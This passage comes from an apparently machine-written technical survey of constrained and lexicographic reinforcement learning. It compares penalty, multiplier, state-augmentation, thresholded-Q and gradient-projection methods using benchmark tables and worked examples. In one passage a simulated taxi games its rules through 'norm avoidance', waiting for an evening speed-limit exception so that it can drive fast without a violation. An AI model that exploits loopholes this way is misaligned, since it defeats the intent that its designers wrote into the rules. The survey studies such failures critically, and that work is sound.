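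| PointGoal | 21.8 / 22.0 | 6.4 / 25.1 | 23.8 / 23.7 |

CSPO met the limit on all nine tasks and had the highest return of the three on seven. On HalfCheetah, its return was well below that of the PID multiplier and some of the other methods. CPO ended over the limit on at least four tasks, by up to a third.

The paper also counts how often each method went over the limit during training, which lasted 500 rounds, and how many rounds it took to get back under:

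| Task | Ordinary: violations / recovery | PID: violations / recovery | CSPO: violations / recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 122 / 14.0 | 135 / 8.9 | 123 / 5.2 |
| Humanoid | 140 / 9.7 | 124 / 6.5 | 101 / 4.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 110 / 26.3 | 118 / 9.3 | 40 / 8.2 |
| Hopper | 83 / 20.7 | 114 / 9.5 | 13 / 2.3 |
| Swimmer | 28 / 8.7 | 116 / 12.8 | 20 / 4.4 |
| CarButton | 214 / 11.8 | 108 / 12.3 | 116 / 4.5 |
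| CarGoal | 141 / 7.2 | 148 / 6.1 | 117 / 4.2 |
| PointButton | 83 / 5.1 | 125 / 5.0 | 104 / 3.7 |
| PointGoal | 112 / 7.1 | 144 / 6.5 | 66 / 3.1 |

The PID multiplier recovered faster than the ordinary one on seven of the nine tasks, as expected from its design, but it also went over the limit more often on seven. CSPO recovered fastest of the three on every task and usually had the fewest violations, but it still broke the limit more than 100 times on five tasks.

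Part of the faster recovery comes from combining a multiplier with a penalty. APPO, an earlier method that adds a fixed quadratic penalty, recovered in three to five rounds on every task and beat CSPO on Ant, Humanoid and HalfCheetah. But APPO went over the limit about as often as the ordinary multiplier on most tasks, so CSPO's scaled correction seems to prevent some violations. CSPO also needs tuning. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.85 for the running and swimming robots and 0.3 for navigation. An automatic schedule gave similar compliance but didn't consistently improve the return.

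The method of Sun and colleagues, FCPO, takes an exact penalty and limits how far each update can move the policy. It splits the resulting problem into three simpler steps, one of which updates a multiplier. It therefore still adapts a price during training, but the exact penalty lets it start from a policy that breaks the limit. They compared it with four methods on eight tasks, again with a cost limit of 25. The table shows return and cost for three of the five:

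| Task | PID multiplier | P3O | FCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle | 86.6 / 46.9 | 56.1 / 1.0 | 96.2 / 13.7 |
| CarCircle | 35.6 / 35.0 | 37.3 / 64.7 | 38.7 / 16.1 |
| PointGoal | 9.4 / 28.6 | 0.8 / 27.9 | 21.3 / 29.8 |
| CarGoal | 12.2 / 24.6 | −0.1 / 15.7 | 24.0 / 31.4 |
| Ant | 3,271 / 30.0 | 2,790 / 7.1 | 3,336 / 17.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,002 / 2.2 | 1,899 / 27.8 | 3,053 / 5.1 |
| Swimmer | 41 / 23.2 | 21 / 42.9 | 147 / 19.4 |
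| Humanoid | 6,408 / 36.5 | 5,986 / 285.8 | 6,620 / 5.9 |

FCPO had the highest return on all eight tasks and met the limit on six. P3O uses the same kind of penalty and did far worse, so an exact penalty isn't enough on its own. P3O's CarCircle figures are identical to CPO's, which is probably a copying error. The evaluation used models trained from one random seed and tested on ten others, so the table gives little information about how much results would differ between training runs. The paper's training curves cover five runs, and FCPO's varied less than those of the other methods.

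In both papers, agents trained with the PID multiplier got little reward on the two Goal tasks. Bad tuning by one team is therefore unlikely to explain the result, although the two teams may have used similar settings.

Sun and colleagues also varied the weight $\sigma$ from 5 to 40. Returns changed by less than 10% on every task, and the average cost stayed within the limit on the same tasks, except on Humanoid at $\sigma = 40$, where it reached 25.8. The theory predicts this once $\sigma$ is above the threshold, but the adaptive multiplier could also make up for a poor choice of weight.

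### Putting the budget in the state

A multiplier also penalises costs within the limit. If a robot may spend ten seconds per shift in the walkway, an ordinary Lagrangian penalises the first second as heavily as the eleventh. If the penalty is to apply only to shifts that exceed the limit, the agent's state must include how much of the budget remains. State augmentation adds this remaining budget or, equivalently, the cost so far.

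*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) leaves the reward unchanged while the accumulated cost is within the limit. An episode that exceeds the limit loses $\lambda$ times its entire cost, including the part within the limit, so the penalty jumps when the cost crosses the limit. The paper proves that an infinite $\lambda$ forbids every such episode, and that some finite $\lambda$ is enough to keep the average cost within the limit.

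The published version, *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues), gives a small example with a cost limit of 4. Two routes each earn 8 at a cost of 5, and a third earns 3 at a cost of 3. The agent must choose each route at least 10% of the time. Under a Lagrangian penalty, the third route scores highest when $3 - 3\lambda > 8 - 5\lambda$, or $\lambda > 2.5$. If the penalty applies only to the two routes over the limit, the condition is $3 > 8 - 5\lambda$, or $\lambda > 1$. Jiang and colleagues try weights in steps of 0.1 and report 2.6 and 1.1 for these two cases. At 1.1, each route over the limit scores 2.5 and the third scores 3, so the reward is penalty-dominated with a gap of 0.5.

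Both penalties lead to the same policy, which takes the low-cost route 80% of the time and earns 4 on average. (The paper gives its average cost as 3.8, but the figures work out to 3.4.) Neither leads to the best policy under the limit on average cost, which would take a high-cost route half the time, earn 5.5 and cost exactly 4. The smaller weight is easier to reach but doesn't lead to a better policy.

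In 2023, Jiang and colleagues also compared fixed penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 1, 5 and 10 in an eight-by-eight grid with pits. The agent earned 100 at the goal and lost 1 per step. Each pit added between 1 and 1.5 to the cost, which had a limit of 2. Weights of 1, 5 and 10, a tenfold range, all gave high reward within the limit, while a weight of 0.001 behaved much like no penalty. The agent also screened its actions by predicted cost, which may have made the choice of weight less critical. Jiang and colleagues say that other environments might need different settings.

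*Saute RL* applies the idea to a ban on exceeding the budget. On the car task, its average cost was 0.22, compared with 13.7 for the PID multiplier, and its average return was only about 3% lower. At least 99% of episodes had no cost, so the few failures must have had an average cost of 22 or more.

### When a fixed penalty does as well

The main technical case for a constrained method arises when some violations are allowed and the best policy uses the full allowance by mixing compliant and violating plans. Under a complete ban, no such mixture is needed, and any fixed penalty above the threshold makes the best policy compliant. An adaptive multiplier takes time to adjust, and the agent may learn to violate in the meantime.

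Constrained methods also have their own settings. Belouadah and colleagues varied the ordinary multiplier's starting value and learning rate. High starting values often made the agent too cautious, while low ones could leave it over the limit for long periods. A badly chosen fixed penalty causes much the same failures, but a multiplier can eventually correct itself. This makes a multiplier more useful when the designer can't estimate how much the agent gains from a violation, as with the six torque-limited robots.

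These benchmarks allow an average cost of up to 25 per episode, so violations are common enough to measure. If the limit were one serious accident in 100,000 shifts, there would be almost no accidents to use in adjusting the multiplier. A robot with ten times the permitted accident rate would have a 90% chance of having no accidents in 1,000 shifts, in which case the multiplier would fall.

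## Can an agent learn ranked objectives separately?

An agent can learn one value function for violations and another for the task, and use the second only to choose among actions that are about equally safe. This matches Hausner's theorem, which represents strict priorities as several numbers compared in order. With separate value functions, the size of the penalty no longer matters, but the designer has to decide how similar in safety two actions must be to count as tied.

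### Choosing by safety, then by parcels

For the warehouse robot, let $Q_1$ be minus the predicted probability of a violation and $Q_2$ the predicted share of parcels delivered. Lexicographic action selection first narrows the available actions $A$ to

$$A_1 = \{a \in A : Q_1(s,a) \ge \max_{a' \in A} Q_1(s,a') - \delta\},$$

where $\delta$ is the tolerance. The robot then takes the action in $A_1$ with the highest $Q_2$. With more objectives, it repeats the narrowing step for each one in order.

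Suppose the robot picks one of three plans at the start of a shift:

| Plan | True violation rate | Predicted violation rate | Parcels delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going round | 0% | 0.02% | 0.50 |
| Back corridor | 0% | 0.05% | 0.70 |
| Fast plan | 2% | 1.90% | 0.98 |

If the robot knew the true rates, it could use a tolerance of zero. Going round and taking the back corridor would tie, and it would choose the corridor because that delivers more parcels. With the predicted rates, a tolerance of zero makes the robot go round, so an error of 0.03 percentage points reduces deliveries by a fifth. Estimation error almost always breaks exact ties. A tolerance of 0.1 percentage points restores the right choice, but a tolerance of 2 points also allows the fast plan.

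This calculation doesn't use a penalty $M$. Scoring a violation as −1,000 instead of −1 would multiply $Q_1$ and its errors by 1,000, but the agent would still make the same choice if the designer rescaled the tolerance too. However, the tolerance has to be larger than the estimation error and smaller than any difference in risk that matters, which is hard when violations are rare. For example, the difference between violation rates of 0.02% and 0.03% reaches two standard errors only after about 200,000 shifts on each plan.

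### A taxi with two value functions

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) applies this scheme to a simulated taxi. A separate program determines which rules apply in each situation, using arguments supplied by stakeholders such as the taxi company and the police. The taxi learns one value function for expected violations and another for reward.

In one worked example, a taxi's customer is waiting by the road. Stopping there is worth 100 points and driving on to a parking spot at 70 km/h is worth 80, but each breaks a rule. Driving at 50 km/h is worth 60 and driving at 30 km/h is worth 40, and neither breaks a rule. The taxi therefore drives at 50 km/h, the highest-scoring option that breaks no rule. Alcaraz adds a tolerance partly because unfinished training can leave equally good actions with slightly different values, such as 0.999 and 0.998.

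The experiments used a taxi on a 10-by-10 grid, with rules against driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. After two million training steps, the taxi scored 77 out of 79 on one task. On another, it reached the maximum score without a violation. When allowed one violation, it cut across the pavement to save time.

The taxi reached the maximum score by exploiting an exception to the speed limit for passengers who were running late in the evening. Waiting carried no penalty until a passenger was on board, so the taxi waited for the evening and then drove fast. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. Ranking violations first can't prevent it, because the taxi commits no violations.

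Separate value functions can also use different discount factors. Alcaraz recommends not discounting violations in tasks of limited length, so that a late violation counts as much as an early one. However, the reported experiments used a discount factor of 0.99.

### Thresholds, and agents that never arrive

The idea goes back to Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári's *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning* (1998). They saw it as most useful for problems with several optimal solutions, where one can use a further criterion to choose among them. They gave optimality conditions for a special class of problems in which a policy can be evaluated on each criterion independently.

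Their method led to thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, which treats all values above a threshold $\tau_i$ as equal:

$$\hat{Q}_i(s,a) = \min(\tau_i,\, Q_i(s,a)).$$

With a threshold of −0.1% on violations, the robot would treat plans with violation rates of 0.01% and 0.05% as tied. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Czarnecki, 2018) adapted the method to neural networks. Clipping values during training introduces a bias, so this version learns them unclipped and accepts actions whose values are within a fixed slack of the best action's. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) illustrates the difference with a journey. A threshold requires arrival within 30 minutes, while slack allows a trip up to 20% slower than the fastest one.

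Both versions also take their Q-learning target from the Bellman equation, which holds only if the best next action doesn't depend on how the agent reached its current state. A threshold can break that condition. If the robot may spend ten seconds per shift in the walkway, a five-second crossing is acceptable when it has used none of that time but not when it has used eight seconds. An ordinary Q-value for the junction is the same in both cases.

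Vamplew and others had already found this failure for objectives that accumulate reward along the way. One remedy is state augmentation, as in *Saute RL*. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) also augments the state, for a planner that first minimises the largest cost on a route. The state includes the largest cost so far, even while the planner optimises other objectives.

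Tercan and Prabhu found a second failure, in mazes where the agent's first priority is to reach a goal and its second is to avoid bad squares. Suppose the goal is worth 1 and is two steps away through a bad square, or four steps away by a detour that avoids bad squares. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, the direct route is worth 0.9, waiting one step and then taking the direct route is worth 0.81, and the detour is worth 0.729.

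- With a threshold of 1, only the last step into the goal reaches the threshold. Everywhere else the agent maximises progress towards the goal, so it drives through the bad square.
- Without discounting, every action is worth 1, including waiting, because the agent could still reach the goal later. Nothing then favours going there, and the agent may never arrive.
- With slack, the agent can take the detour only if the slack is at least 0.171. Waiting costs only 0.09, so the same slack allows it to wait at every step.

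The value of waiting is calculated as if the agent will head for the goal from the next step on, but at that step the same calculation allows it to wait again.

### Convergence and its conditions

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, developed versions for both value-based and policy-gradient training. Their value-based method uses the selection rule above and also changes the target for each value function:

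$$y_i = r_i + \gamma_i \max_{a' \in A_{i-1}(s')} Q_i(s',a').$$

Here $A_{i-1}(s')$ contains only the actions that the higher-ranked objectives allow, so the parcel estimate isn't based on the robot taking a forbidden shortcut later.

They prove that this method finds a lexicographically optimal policy if there are finitely many states and actions, rewards are bounded, and the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Future rewards must be discounted unless every policy eventually ends the episode, and the learning rates must shrink at a suitable pace. The tolerance must also be positive but smaller than the smallest difference between the true values of any two actions. Read literally, this condition rules out exact ties, which are the only cases where a lower-ranked objective matters. It presumably means the smallest nonzero difference, which a designer will rarely know in advance.

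For an arbitrary tolerance $\tau$, they prove that the eventual loss on the top objective is at most

$$\frac{\tau}{1-\gamma}.$$

A tolerance of 0.1 percentage points is harmless if the robot chooses once per shift among plans like those in the table. If it applies the tolerance at every step, small risks can add up, as Huemer objects, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ the bound on the extra violation risk is 10 percentage points.

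The policy-gradient version never compares individual actions. Once training has reached a level $k_1$ on the top objective, it solves

$$\max_\theta K_2(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad K_1(\theta) \ge k_1 - \tau,$$

where $K_1$ and $K_2$ measure performance on the two objectives. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the constraint, so the method resembles the constrained ones but takes its limit from what the agent has achieved. This helps when a designer wants the safest possible policy and doesn't know how safe that is. The proof requires each lower-ranked objective to train on a slower timescale than the one above it. The method then inherits the guarantees of the algorithm it builds on, which for A2C means convergence to a local optimum. Neither version guarantees safety during training.

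Skalse and colleagues compared their methods with RCPO and two other constrained methods on three tasks, with ten runs each:

- In a pole-balancing task with a safe zone for the cart, the lexicographic methods were all quite safe. The value-based one earned about as much reward as unconstrained training, while the policy-gradient ones reduced the cost further and earned less.
- In a grid with unsafe squares, where 10% of moves went in a random direction, the value-based method was the safest of all but earned no reward. The policy-gradient versions were about as safe as RCPO and earned the most.
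- At a busy road junction, every method crashed about as often as a random driver. They still learned to reach the destination more often.

The grid result looks like the inaction trap, which a small tolerance can't prevent when every route to the goal carries a risk larger than that tolerance. Skalse and colleagues describe the junction result as failing gracefully because the agent still improved on the lower-ranked objective, but a designer who ranked avoiding collisions first would probably prefer a car that stopped.

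### Removing actions in continuous control

Robots often choose from a continuous range of movements, which an algorithm can't list one by one. Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, handle this with an indicator $c_i(s,a)$. It is 1 if the action is within a tolerance of the best on objective $i$, and 0 otherwise. For $n$ objectives, the combined value is

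$$Q_{\succ}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \ln c_i(s,a) + Q_n(s,a).$$

An allowed action adds $\ln 1 = 0$, so its value is $Q_n$. A forbidden action adds $\ln 0$, which is minus infinity. The policy chooses actions with probability proportional to $e^{Q_\succ}$, so a forbidden action has a probability of exactly zero. An infinite penalty on violations made all risky plans equally bad. That doesn't happen here, because $Q_1$ still measures how risky each action is, and the infinite value applies only after the tolerance has ruled the action out.

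The method, PSQD, learns the objectives in order of priority. It can also combine separately trained value functions, though the combination may not work well without further training. In one test, an agent had to reach a goal above an obstacle shaped like an upside-down U. The combined agent never hit the obstacle, but it sometimes drove into the U and got stuck, because its value function for reaching the goal was based on driving straight through. Retraining that value function on stored data, with the forbidden actions removed, taught the agent to go around. It then did about as well as a standard path planner.

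Rietz and colleagues also compared methods that started with a good policy for avoiding the obstacle and then learned to reach the goal. Only PSQD kept collisions at zero throughout. The other methods included SAC and PPO with an added term that kept them close to the original safe policy, and a version of PSQD that used penalties instead of removing actions. Some of these reached the goal faster by going through the obstacle. PSQD also kept a simulated robot arm with a nine-dimensional action space out of a forbidden region.

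These comparisons did not include the policy-gradient methods of Skalse and colleagues. For every objective except the last, PSQD also needs a tolerance in the units of that objective's Q-values. Rietz and colleagues acknowledge that these tolerances can be hard to set, and suggest inspecting the Q-values in a few important states. If an error in $Q_1$ makes a dangerous action appear safe, removing actions based on $Q_1$ will not exclude it.

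### When the gradients conflict

A policy network has one set of parameters for all its objectives, so an update that improves deliveries can increase violations. Gradient projection removes the harmful part of the update. Suppose a network has two parameters, the safety gradient is $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and the delivery gradient is $g_2 = (-1, 1)$. Following $g_2$ would reduce safety, because $g_1 \cdot g_2 = -1$. The closest direction that doesn't reduce safety, to a first approximation, is

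$$d = g_2 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_1\rVert^2}\, g_1 = (0, 1).$$

Multiplying the safety reward by 100 would multiply $g_1$ by 100 but leave $d$ unchanged, so the penalty's scale has no effect here either.

The approximation holds only for very small updates. If safety is already near a peak, even a move at right angles to its gradient reduces it slightly. Tercan and Prabhu therefore require the update to point at least an angle $\Delta$ inside the boundary of the safe region. With $\Delta = 10°$, the update in the example becomes about $(0.14, 0.80)$, which improves safety a little and improves deliveries slightly less than before.

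This was tested on the kind of maze where thresholded Q-learning fails. In 7 of 10 training runs, the agent learned a policy with a 90% success rate when the main aim was to avoid bad squares, compared with 4 of 10 when it was to reach the goal. On a task with six ranked objectives, both thresholded Q-learning and projection without the extra angle failed.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LPPG-RL*, return to projection without the extra angle. With $M$ objectives, each update solves

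$$\min_d \lVert d - g_M\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_i \cdot d \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } i.$$

To stop high-priority objectives from getting stuck, the method picks a random cut-off $N$ before each update and ignores all objectives ranked below it. If no useful direction exists, it lowers the cut-off by one and tries again. An iterative projection algorithm solves the problem up to 20 times faster than general-purpose software, but the advantage disappears at around 100 objectives.

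The convergence theorem caps the learning rate at $2\,g_i \cdot d/(L_i\lVert d\rVert^2)$ for each objective, where $L_i$ bounds the curvature. In the two-parameter example, $g_1 \cdot d$ is zero, so the largest permitted learning rate is also zero. The guarantee is therefore weakest when objectives conflict, and the extra angle addresses this problem.

In the experiments, an agent had to stay on a map, avoid an obstacle and reach one or two goals, in that order of priority. The table gives average scores over ten runs. An obstacle score of 0 means the agent never entered the obstacle.

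| Method | One goal: obstacle / goal | Two goals: obstacle / first / second |
|---|---|---|
| Tercan and Prabhu's projection | −19 / 714 | 0 / 631 / 246 |
| Lexicographic PPO (Skalse and colleagues) | −20 / 740 | −10 / 753 / 382 |
| LPPG without random cut-offs | −12 / 704 | 0 / 199 / 604 |
| LPPG | 0 / 427 | 0 / 587 / 459 |

Only the full method, LPPG, avoided the obstacle in both tasks and reached all the goals. Qiu and colleagues attribute the other methods' failures partly to thresholds and multiplier settings that are hard to tune. But in the one-goal task, LPPG scored 98 for staying on the map, the top priority, while the other three scored 100, so a strict lexicographic comparison would rank LPPG last. Qiu and colleagues reasonably attribute the difference to leftover exploration noise, but this means that even the evaluation needs a tolerance for small differences.

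They also trained a simulated humanoid to stay upright, move forward and save energy, in that order of priority. It scored higher for moving than a humanoid trained with PPO on the usual weighted reward (108 against 62) and used less energy, but scored slightly lower for staying upright (543 against 571). Staying upright earns 5 points per step, so both humanoids fell after about 110 steps, and the result is weak evidence of how the method would perform on a robot that can walk.

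Researchers have begun using similar projections for language models. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trains a student model using several specialist models. For each answer the student writes, the method finds the highest-priority objective on which the answer falls short and uses the matching specialist to correct the answer. It then adjusts any part of the correction that conflicts with a higher-priority specialist.

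### Counting violations in each episode

The *Saute RL* experiments showed that a low average can hide a few terrible episodes. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) tested whether the training objective affects how often such episodes occur. The experiments used Craftax, a survival game in which killing harmless animals is an easy way to get food. An unconstrained agent killed at least one harmless animal in 95% of episodes.

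Their method gives each episode a single score based on its return $R$ and number of violations $v$:

$$u = \sigma\big(12\,(k + \tfrac12 - v)\big)\,R - \rho v,$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $k$ is the number of violations allowed and $\rho$ is a small charge for each one. With $k = 1$ and $\rho = 1$, an episode with a return of 35 scores 33.9 after one kill and −1.9 after two. The agent also observes its running totals, so it can tell when it has used its allowance.

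Singh and colleagues compared this agent with a Lagrangian agent and one trained on a weighted sum, choosing versions with similar returns. Each figure comes from about 2,400 episodes across three training runs:

| | Per-episode budget | Lagrangian | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 34.2 | 34.3 | 35.3 |
| Episodes with more than one kill | 0.4% | 1.3% | 13.8% |
| Average kills in the worst tenth of episodes | 1.04 | 1.14 | 2.20 |

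All the methods lay along the same curve on a plot of average return against average violations, so the per-episode budget reduced the number of bad episodes without lowering average return. The weighted-sum agent did not achieve this when given the same running totals, which suggests that the objective made the difference. But the advantage over the Lagrangian agent was small, and a heavier weight brought the weighted-sum agent's worst tenth down to 1.18 kills at a return of 32.9.

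The difference was larger in a second task, which limited how much wood the agent could cut. The budget agent had more than one violation in 10% of episodes, against 55% for the Lagrangian agent, and its worst tenth of episodes averaged 1.14 violations, against 3.73. The budget agent's two figures can both be right only if most of its bad episodes came from one of the three training runs, because any run with more than one violation in 10% of its episodes must average at least 2 in its worst tenth. Singh and colleagues do report that one run collapsed. They did not compare their method with *Saute RL*, which also tracks a budget within each episode.

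Although the score follows a lexicographic rule, the agent doesn't learn the objectives separately. For returns between 0 and 40, every episode over the budget scores below every episode within it, so this is a penalty-dominated reward with a gap of about 0.9. As with the warehouse robot's penalty, rare violations can still be worthwhile, because exceeding the budget in 1% of episodes lowers the average score by only about 0.36.
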